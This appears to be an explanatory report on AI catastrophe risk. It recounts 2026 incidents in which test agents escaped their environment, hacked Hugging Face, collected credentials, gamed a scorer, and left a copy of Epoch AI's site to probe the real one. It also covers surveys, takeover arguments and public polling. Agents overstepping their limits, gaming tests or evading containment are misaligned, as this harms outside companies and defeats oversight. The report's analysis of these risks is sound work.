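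Epoch AI noticed AI agents probing its website while it was happening, and Trajectory Labs discovered the probing by reading the agents' transcripts. The two organisations moved the test to a copy of the site, but some agents worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, the agents reached no private data. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not verified this.

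People can also blame AI for failures it did not cause. After computer outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation regulator in November, the Homeland Security secretary repeated a contact's theory that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators traced the outages to a network with too little capacity, a software bug and a router installation.

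### Early loss of control or careless testing?

Those who see July as an early loss of control stress how much the agents did without direction. The agents divided the work, kept at it for days and attacked a company unrelated to their instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told NPR that it was the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's cyber operations (*OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*). Some agents dropped their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This fits an old prediction in AI safety research that systems with very different goals will acquire access and resources because these help with almost any goal.

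In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, law professor Kate Klonick (2026) argues that OpenAI switched off its own safeguards, set up its test badly and then described the result in a way that advertised its models. She wants Congress to require incident reports, independent audits of testing, and compensation for outsiders who are harmed. None of these proposals depends on believing that AI might take over. California made a similar, unproven allegation when it sued OpenAI on 17 November.

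Several security experts agree with her about the testing. Researchers cited in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* said that the attack was loud and used old techniques, and that somebody should have stopped it. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey said the agents had cheated on a task they were given rather than run amok. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research replied in the same article that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. He would call the agents rogue because their behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but he does not mean that they had malicious goals.

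Some people went further than Klonick and dismissed the affair as marketing. Platformer called that ridiculous because OpenAI's models had hacked a partner, the company had not noticed for days, and the police had become involved.

Klonick wrote a month before OpenAI published its full account. That account supports her point about oversight, since OpenAI missed warnings and left its monitors off. It fits less well with her claim that "someone left the door open", because OpenAI says it had tested the closed environment and the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. OpenAI has an interest in saying this, and METR and Redwood did not check it.

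Careless testing can explain how the agents reached the internet, but not why hundreds of them then attacked another company instead of reporting that they were stuck. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

A later measurement supports the more reassuring view. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, attempts to compromise infrastructure became more than 100 times rarer. Ordinary users are therefore much safer than the July tests suggest. But rare misbehaviour still adds up over many runs. If half of all agents misbehaved in a test, a hundredfold reduction would leave 1 in 200, or 5,000 cases in a million runs. The Gemini agents also misbehaved with the model's built-in protections switched on, although their instructions pushed them unusually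 hard.

### How far the incidents go towards catastrophe

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides a possible path to disaster into steps and insists that each needs its own evidence. The table applies these steps to the July breach.

| Step | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| An AI system behaves dangerously | Yes, in hundreds of agents |
| It has serious effects in the real world | Yes, on a limited scale |
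| The damage spreads widely | Only to a few companies |
| People fail to stop it | No, though OpenAI was slow |
| Civilisation suffers a catastrophe | No |
| People cannot recover | No |

The breach is strong evidence for the first two steps, because it shows that current systems can do unintended damage to people who never agreed to the test. Amodei fears that a more capable group of agents could take over the internet, which he thinks could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He is assuming that the third step will follow as models improve. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that companies have run such tests for years and that only the models' abilities have changed. If he is right, accidents will probably get bigger unless testing improves too. Such accidents would still fall far short of human extinction, because people live all over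 the world and many would survive even an enormous failure of computer systems.

The agents sought control of computers to get a better score, and showed no sign of wanting power over people. Some volunteered to end their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer worked, which a system intent on surviving would not do. This is only partly comforting, because agents that sacrifice themselves for a group can achieve more together than the same number working alone.

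Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a slower path, in which people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back. This can happen without a break-in, so the July breach and its limited damage are weak evidence of how serious that danger is.

### What four years without a catastrophe can show

ChatGPT has been public for four years, and nothing close to a global catastrophe has happened. That is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to carry a 10 percent or a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe each year. Four safe years had a 66 percent chance of happening if the annual risk is 10 percent, and a 99.6 percent chance if it is 0.1 percent. That person should lower their confidence in the higher risk, but only from 50 percent to about 40 percent.

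Even that assumes the risk has been the same every year. Most people who fear extinction think the danger will come from systems far more capable than today's. On their theory, four safe years were to be expected, so the record gives them no reason to change their minds.

This also makes their theory hard to test, and a sceptic can fairly ask what would count against it if every safe year fits. The best answer is to predict smaller events. If the worriers are right, more capable models should overstep their limits more often under the same test conditions, and some should start hiding their actions from people or resisting attempts to stop them. If alignment training works, those rates should fall as models improve. OpenAI says it is training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. OpenAI could repeat the July test in a properly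 isolated system and publish the results.

The security company Manifold examined 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents caused harm their operators had not intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, companies took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident, fully explained the cause in 24 percent of cases, and named the exact model and version in 12 percent. Without that information, nobody outside the companies can tell whether newer models overstep their limits more often than older ones.

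## What experts expect and how far to trust them

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate its probability from past cases, the way insurers do for house fires. Every figure for p(doom) is therefore a judgement. Experts have given figures from about 0.1% to near certainty, partly because they were answering different questions.

### The largest recurring survey

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024. It published the latest results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake.

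The survey has three versions of its main question about extinction, assigned at random. In the basic version, respondents estimate how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version covers only disasters that happen because people cannot control advanced AI, and a third covers only the next 100 years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the full wording.

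Answers to the basic version had a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent. Across all three versions, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

The median for the basic version doubled in about a year, from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points, from 16.2 percent. People like round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few of them change their minds.

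People who worry about AI might be more likely to reply, which would inflate these figures. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and not mentioning risk in the invitation. In 2023, 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so hardly anyone quit over the questions about extinction. Respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else. These checks make it unlikely that committed worriers produced the 2023 result. They are weaker evidence about the 2024 survey, which had a lower response rate, and no evidence about people who never opened the email. Researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented too, since their employers now publish less.

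The median respondent thinks humanity will probably avoid such a disaster. AI Impacts says it cannot tell how much of the 10 percent refers to literal extinction, but suspects from written comments that the share is low. Asked about the next 30 years, 83 percent of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about false information such as deepfakes, and 46 percent about powerful AI with the wrong goals.

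Respondents were also split on which speed of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34 percent choosing a faster one, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one.

### How the question changes the answer

In the same survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Their even-odds date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and the survey team cannot fully explain the 56-year gap.

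The extinction questions have a similar problem. In 2023 the median answer was 10 percent for the version limited to loss of control and 5 percent for the basic version. These medians are inconsistent, because the basic version includes every disaster that the narrower one covers. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers.

Changing the format of the question can change the result far more. AI Impacts describes an experiment in which people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts knows of no other study with such a large effect, and doubts that researchers who write "5 percent" mean one in millions. But the experiment is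 a good reason not to read much into the difference between 5 and 10 percent.

Open questions get different results. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the centre asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3 percent named existential risk, according to Portfolio. The response rate was 4 percent, lower than in any of AI Impacts' surveys. The two results are compatible, because someone can put the risk of an eventual disaster at 10 percent and still worry more about fraud this year.

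The word "catastrophe" can also be misleading. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They judged 18 of them more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would be about 800 times as deadly as one that killed a million people.

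Even professionals can misreport what they asked experts. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), experts predicted what share of their fellow panellists would say, in 2030, that AI had developed along the lines of a "rapid" scenario. Their average answer was 23 percent. The institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected the report after readers objected.

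Who is surveyed matters as much as how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question almost identical to AI Impacts' basic version to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. The mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. People who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, but the survey also took place more than two years later, which may explain some of the difference.

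### Experts and superforecasters

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article reports the overall medians. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress until 2030.

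| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The gap between the last two rows supports slowing down, and both optimists and pessimists on the panel said that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. But the experts were comparing two possible worlds, not estimating the effect of a policy. Progress might be slow because AI is harder to build than expected, and that would make it less dangerous in ways that a treaty could not reproduce.

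The same people think smaller disasters are much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. The panel therefore expects serious accidents but thinks very few will become global catastrophes.

Superforecasters have been less worried than experts for years. The institute held a tournament from June to October 2022 in which both groups forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. For a catastrophe, the medians were 20 percent among experts and 9 percent among superforecasters. Ezra Karger, a researcher at the institute, explains in 80,000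 Hours' *#200* that it was already using almost the same definition of a catastrophe.

The median expert in the tournament put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 12 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.1 percent. The superforecasters' figure has hardly changed since, despite four years of rapid progress in AI. The experts' figure has fallen by more than half, but the 2026 panel consists of different people, so the drop may only reflect whom the institute invited.

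Discussion does little to close the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed strongly. The worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. Neither side moved far, and the answers to the best questions they found would probably close only about a twentieth of the gap. Waiting a few years for evidence may therefore not produce agreement.

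Ignorance of the arguments explains some of the disagreement among researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas. But ignorance can't explain most of the disagreement, because in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave risk estimates that were similar to everyone else's or only somewhat higher.

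### Estimates from named researchers

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade became the best-known figure of September 2026. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes it correctly, but a summary above the article changes "within a decade" to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four and makes the danger sound much more immediate.

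Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent risk within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk at 10 percent or more, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss.

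*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that these figures rest on different assumptions. Irving gave no date, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Other researchers avoid numbers. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term", but "meaningful" could mean 2 percent or 40 percent.

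These people know unreleased models better than most survey respondents do, but they are also the ones who chose to speak. Nanda and Irving appeared in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts and acknowledges they are not a representative sample. Members of safety teams are overrepresented, and people tend to join those teams because they are already worried. Their figures are good evidence that some well-informed people are afraid, but they don't reliably indicate what the typical AI engineer thinks.

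### The case that everyone dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares made the best-known argument for near-certain doom in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares applies it to any smarter-than-human AI built with methods remotely like today's. The argument has six steps:

1. Human intelligence is not an upper limit, so AI can become far more capable than people.
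2. Developers grow AI models instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model's behaviour improves, and nobody can read its goals in those numbers.
3. Training for good behaviour doesn't reliably produce good goals. Evolution selected humans for having children, and humans invented contraception.
4. A superintelligent system could pursue almost any goal better with more energy and materials, and without people who might switch it off. It would not need to hate anyone.
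5. People would lose the conflict. A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can't predict the moves but can predict the result.
6. Engineers usually learn from failures. The first failure with such a system would leave nobody to learn from it.

Few researchers dispute the first step, and the second is largely true of current models. The third has some support, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to raise a test score in a way nobody intended. But unlike evolution, developers inspect and retrain their models every day, and most models do roughly what users want most of the time.

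The last three steps concern systems that don't exist, so nobody can test them directly. Near-certainty about the conclusion also requires near-certainty about every step. If each of the last four steps had a 95 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain would have an 81 percent chance. At 70 percent each, it would have a 24 percent chance. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that many routes lead to the same end, so blocking one doesn't help much. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that several routes exist, but they demand evidence for every step of each one.

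### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the main opposing argument in *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. They compare AI to electricity, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They begin by separating three things that people often treat as one: inventing a better model, turning it into a useful product, and getting organisations to adopt the product.

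Adoption of new technology is slow because people and institutions have to change. Factories needed decades to get much benefit from electric motors, since they first had to rearrange their buildings and their work. Hospitals, banks and power companies adopt new software even more slowly, because regulators watch them and their mistakes can do serious harm.

This delay should give people time to find an AI system's faults while they can do little harm, because the system has to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that being intelligent is different from having power. A system can only do what its access allows, and people can limit that access, monitor the system and install automatic cut-offs, as they do with other dangerous machinery. None of these measures requires the AI to have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore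 want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and they think drastic attempts to prevent superintelligence could make matters worse by concentrating power.

This argument is weakest for AI companies themselves, which can adopt their own models on the day training ends. Thompson and his co-author report that each developer at Anthropic has contributed at least eight times as much code since early 2025, and that increase didn't require any hospital or bank to change. They also describe a limit that supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Companies mostly improve models through reinforcement learning, which works well for coding because a model can practise millions of times on a computer in a few days. That much practice isn't possible for running a company or fighting a war.

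### Where the two cases part

Both sides accept that current training methods cannot guarantee good behaviour. They disagree about whether a sufficiently intelligent AI could take power nobody had given it. If it could, slow adoption would offer little protection, because the AI would not have to wait for customers to adopt it or regulators to approve it. Otherwise, even a badly misaligned AI would fail in ways people could notice and correct.

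Both sides can find support in the summer's incidents. OpenAI's agents got access that nobody had granted them, which Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards are supposed to prevent. But people then noticed, stopped the agents and improved the monitoring, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that this worked because the agents were not yet clever enough to hide.

People on both sides of the debate dislike p(doom) estimates. Yudkowsky considers doom the default outcome but won't put a percentage on it. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from. That is a strong objection to treating "10 percent" as a measurement. But as AI Impacts notes, a government that ignores the estimates is still acting on some view of the risk.

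### Who has been right so far?

The historian Rutger Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, suggests judging the two camps by their record. He writes that one group of experts says reasonable things and keeps being wrong, while another says things that sound insane and keeps being right. His main example of the first group is the AI sceptic Ed Zitron. The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found 25 wrong. Bregman's example of the second group is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2021 that AI agents would be browsing the web by 2026 and that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots.

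The table adds some forecasts that Bregman doesn't discuss.

| Forecast | Made | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050 | 2014 | Undecided, but close to researchers' current date |
| The same people who had said 2062 now say 2076 | 2019 | Researchers later moved to 2042 |
| Web-browsing agents and mass use of chatbots by 2026 | 2021 | Happened |
| Generative AI has peaked | 2024 | Wrong |
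| AI writes 90% of code within six months | March 2025 | Came later than predicted |
| 60% chance that AI helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 2025 | May have come much sooner |
| Most of humanity dies in 2030 | April 2025 | Undecided |

The first row comes from the poll in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), first published in a short version in 2014. The second comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which resurveyed people who had answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey. Their new date was 14 years later than their 2016 one, and they gave it shortly before progress sped up. Most researchers have since been surprised by how quickly AI improved.

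*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that experts saw a 60 percent chance of AI solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. In November 2026, Thompson and his co-author mentioned in passing that AI companies were using unreleased models to solve these problems. If mathematicians confirm such a solution, the panel's experts were probably too cautious, although their forecast allowed for an early success.

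People who warn about AI have also expected progress sooner than it came. Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. More than a year later, AI was writing just over 80 percent of the code at his company. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still need radiologists. Bregman compares one of the worst forecasters in one camp with one of the best in the other, which exaggerates the difference between the camps.

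He is still right that people who expected fast progress have been more accurate than people who expected a plateau. That matters for the danger too, though less than he suggests. Suppose someone starts with a 50 percent chance that progress stalls, a 40 percent chance that it is fast and ends well, and a 10 percent chance that it is fast and ends in catastrophe. If evidence then rules out a stall, the chance of catastrophe doubles to 20 percent, but a good ending is still four times as likely. Both remaining possibilities involve fast progress, so seeing it can't favour one over the other.

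Forecasting capability is also easier than forecasting human extinction. Kokotajlo and others could extrapolate from many years of data on chips, algorithms and test results, but there is no similar record for extinction. AI 2027, a scenario whose lead author is Kokotajlo, has one ending in which AI releases biological weapons in 2030. Bregman says the world is running five months ahead of that scenario, but his figure refers to how fast AI research is speeding up and doesn't show whether AI would want to kill people or be able to.

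Superforecasters have this problem too. They earned their reputation on questions settled within months or a few years, and nobody has shown that the same skill works for events decades away. Their 2.4 percent deserves some weight because they are used to having their forecasts scored and have less personal stake in the answer than people who build AI or campaign against it. But treating it as the correct figure and the experts' estimates as errors would be a mistake.

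### From a probability to a decision

A probability doesn't say what to do until someone compares it with the cost of acting. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a one-year delay in advanced AI costs 6 million lives through later medical advances, a tenth of the wildly optimistic figure used earlier. Suppose also that the delay cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth of its value, for instance from 10 percent to 9. With 8 billion people alive, the delay then saves more lives than it costs, on average, if the original risk is above 0.75 percent:

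8 billion × 0.75% × 1/10 = 6 million

If the extra year cuts the risk by only a hundredth of its value, the two sides balance when the risk is 7.5 percent. The next table gives the average number of lives the delay would save, before subtracting the 6 million.

| Original risk of extinction | Delay cuts it by a tenth | Delay cuts it by a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 million | 0.08 million |
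| 0.75% | 6 million | 0.6 million |
| 2% | 16 million | 1.6 million |
| 7.5% | 60 million | 6 million |
| 10% | 80 million | 8 million |

The delay is worthwhile in both columns at Hubinger's 10 percent and in neither at 0.1 percent. In between, the answer depends on what people would do with the year. Two people who put the risk at 2 percent can therefore disagree about a delay, while someone at 8 percent and someone at 50 percent can agree. For many people, the usefulness of the delay matters more than the size of the risk, but public argument concentrates on the size of the risk, and no survey described here covered the usefulness of a delay.

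Someone who also counts **future generations** will accept a delay at a much lower risk of extinction, because extinction would prevent those future lives too. If 72 billion future people count as much as the 8 billion alive now, the first threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.075 percent. Philosophers disagree about whether people who may never exist should count this way.

A delay would also postpone other benefits, such as higher incomes, cheaper energy and whatever protection AI might offer against pandemics. But it would postpone some of AI's everyday harms too.

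A less careful rival could reverse the result. Suppose the delay gives a rival a 10 percent chance of taking the lead, and a rival in the lead would double the original risk of extinction. If the careful developer stays ahead, the risk falls to 90 percent of its original level. Averaged over both outcomes, the risk is 101 percent of its original level, so the delay makes extinction slightly more likely and also leads to 6 million deaths. The problem disappears if the rival delays too.

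People who work on national security, where fear of falling behind is strongest, don't all conclude that the United States should press on. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes its survey of 111 of them, which the Future of Life Institute supported. The think tank's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61 percent put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept for the sake of American leadership. They answered before the incidents of summer 2026.

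## What the public says it wants

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. They are less consistent about what should be done about it, particularly when a question mentions China.

### How many people think AI is moving too fast

The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, about two weeks after Coxon resigned. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, 8 percent too slowly, and "a quarter" at about the right pace. The AP's own story, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, gives 27 percent for the last group. Both probably describe the same result, since 64, 8 and 27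 add up to 99.

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, had asked a similar question in February. The table compares the AP-NORC results with those in Pew's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The last row includes only people who chose one of the three speeds.

| Answer | Pew, February | AP-NORC, September |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 64% |
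| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | No figure given |
| Too fast, among those who chose a speed | 75% | 65% |

The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast hardly changed between these two polls, although the Hugging Face breach, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation all came between them. The last row suggests a fall, but people who were unsure in February might have said "about right" if they had not had the option of saying they were unsure. YouGov (2026) had already recorded 71 percent for "too fast" in early May, before any of those events, so most people seem to have made up their minds before the summer.

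AP-NORC, Pew and YouGov all find that a clear majority thinks AI is moving too fast, though they sample differently. AP-NORC and Pew recruit their panels at random, while YouGov uses volunteers and adjusts the results to match the population.

This answer doesn't show what people want done. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in several states, said voters weren't angry about any one thing AI had done, but felt that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Such a voter might be satisfied with better protection against redundancy, which would not slow AI training runs.

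CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted between 16 and 18 September. Most preferred to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. They expected it to lead to medical discoveries, but also to create more problems than it solved. More wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it.

### Has worry grown since 2023?

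Only polls that repeat the same question can establish a trend. Gallup (2026) has asked Americans since 2023 whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The share choosing more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Young adults in particular became more negative in the last year.

Fox News found that 63 percent of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points from two years earlier. Gallup found a fall over roughly the same period. Both results could be right, because people can become more worried about a technology while also finding more uses for it.

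Pew's series starts earlier, in 2021, when 37 percent of Americans felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By June 2025 that had risen to 50 percent, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). Americans are therefore warier than before ChatGPT, but the claim that their fear has grown steadily since 2023 is harder to defend.

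Gallup's figure also depends on its middle option. In 2026, 52 percent said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which leaves about 9 percent who thought it does more good. When NBC News asked 1,000 registered voters in February and March whether AI's benefits outweigh its costs, 57 percent said the costs were greater and 34 percent said the benefits were (Washington Times, 2026). Only 9 percent gave neither answer, so far more people took a side than in Gallup's poll. Campaigners and companies can therefore quote whichever poll suits their case when arguing over whether Americans dislike AI or are undecided.

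### Wanting to slow down and stay ahead of China

Most people in the September CBS poll wanted AI development to slow down, and most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. The two wishes are compatible, because if both countries halved their speed, the United States would keep its lead. People who want that outcome have the preferences of a player in an assurance game, who would rather cooperate as long as the other player does too.

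The poll can't show how many people think this way, because its published results don't separate views on a slowdown that China joins from views on one it ignores. Some respondents may want both and never have considered which they would give up.

In a December 2025 poll, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI that manages potential risks to the United States and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. About 8 in 10 chose the careful approach, and 2 in 10 chose rapid development.

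An invented example shows how the same opinions can produce both kinds of result. Out of 100 voters, 50 want both caution and a lead over China but put caution first. Another 15 want both but put the lead first. Of the rest, 25 want only caution and 10 want only the lead. A pollster who asks about each goal separately will report that 90 percent want caution and 75 percent want a lead. A pollster who makes the same voters choose will report 75 percent for caution and 25 percent for the lead. Supporters of racing can quote the first poll, and supporters of a slowdown can quote the second.

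The Fox result still suggests that most voters would give up some speed for more care when the two conflict. But "careful" is an attractive word, and someone can support careful development while being happy with the current pace. *Majority of Voters Alarmed by Speed of AI Innovation* (2026) reports a poll by the same two firms six weeks later, in which 60 percent of registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too fast. That is about 20 points below the support for care.

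In an Axios Harris poll of 2,123 adults in May 2025, 77 percent chose the option to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", as quoted in AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025). The other 23 percent preferred to move fast despite possible errors, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). The wording made the slow option easier to choose, because it included a promise of success and the alternative included a warning of mistakes. Neither option suited someone who expected a slow company to make mistakes too, or to lose to a foreign rival.

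Polls that a campaign group pays for need the same scrutiny. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution on AI, commissioned two surveys from YouGov in 2023. In July, 72 percent of 1,001 voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). In September, 63 percent said regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that the second survey worded the argument "better us than China" in five ways, and that a majority rejected it each time.

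Testing five wordings was good practice, but the sponsor wrote all five. The best reason to believe the result is that a Democratic firm and a Republican one, polling together for Fox, got a similar answer two years later.

AP-NORC took a third approach, asking people to rate the government's priorities one at a time. About 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to the AP's story in the Los Angeles Times. This finding and CBS's can both be true, because a person can agree that the United States should be ahead without thinking it very important.

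The order of the questions can matter as much as their wording. In a 1948 experiment, American pollsters asked whether the United States should admit reporters from communist countries. Only 37 percent of people said yes when that question came first, but 73 percent did when it followed a question about whether communist countries should admit American reporters. Having asked for fair treatment from the other side, they were apparently more willing to offer it themselves.

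Asking first whether China should slow down might likewise increase support for an American slowdown, and asking first about Chinese weapons might reduce it. None of the pollsters described here has published a test of these effects on AI questions. They do control for a simpler problem, the order of the possible answers. Pew Research Center (2026), for instance, swaps the first two answers to its question about concern and excitement, so that neither always benefits from coming first.

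### Which dangers worry people most

Reuters and the polling company Ipsos asked more than 4,400 American adults about several dangers in August 2025. Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited* gives these results:

| Worry | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Political chaos caused by America's rivals, for example through fake videos | 77% |
| Large numbers of people losing work permanently | 71% |
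| Consequences beyond human control | 67% |
| AI's demand for electricity | 61% |

Loss of control came third, only ten points behind the most common worry. "Consequences beyond human control" could mean a machine that kills people or an economy that nobody can control, so the 67 percent includes people with different fears.

Loss of control ranked higher in September 2026, when AP-NORC asked what the government should prioritise. Keeping AI under human control and protecting workers tied at about 8 in 10. The summer's incidents may have contributed, but this was a different question, and people can want the government to prevent something they don't expect. In the CBS poll that month, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

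Public concern about **extinction** is harder to measure. In the AI Policy Institute's July 2023 poll, about three in four Democrats and Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 86 percent of voters believed it could accidentally cause a catastrophe. Both statements are only about what AI could do, so even a superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.1 percent could agree with them. Hardly any researchers in the UCL survey named existential risk as their main worry, and the public might answer an open question the same way.

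**Jobs** rank near the top of the public's concerns whenever pollsters mention them. CBS News (2026) found in May that 65 percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, while 18 percent expected an increase. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share expecting job losses at 7 in 10 and found that people in their teens and twenties were the most pessimistic.

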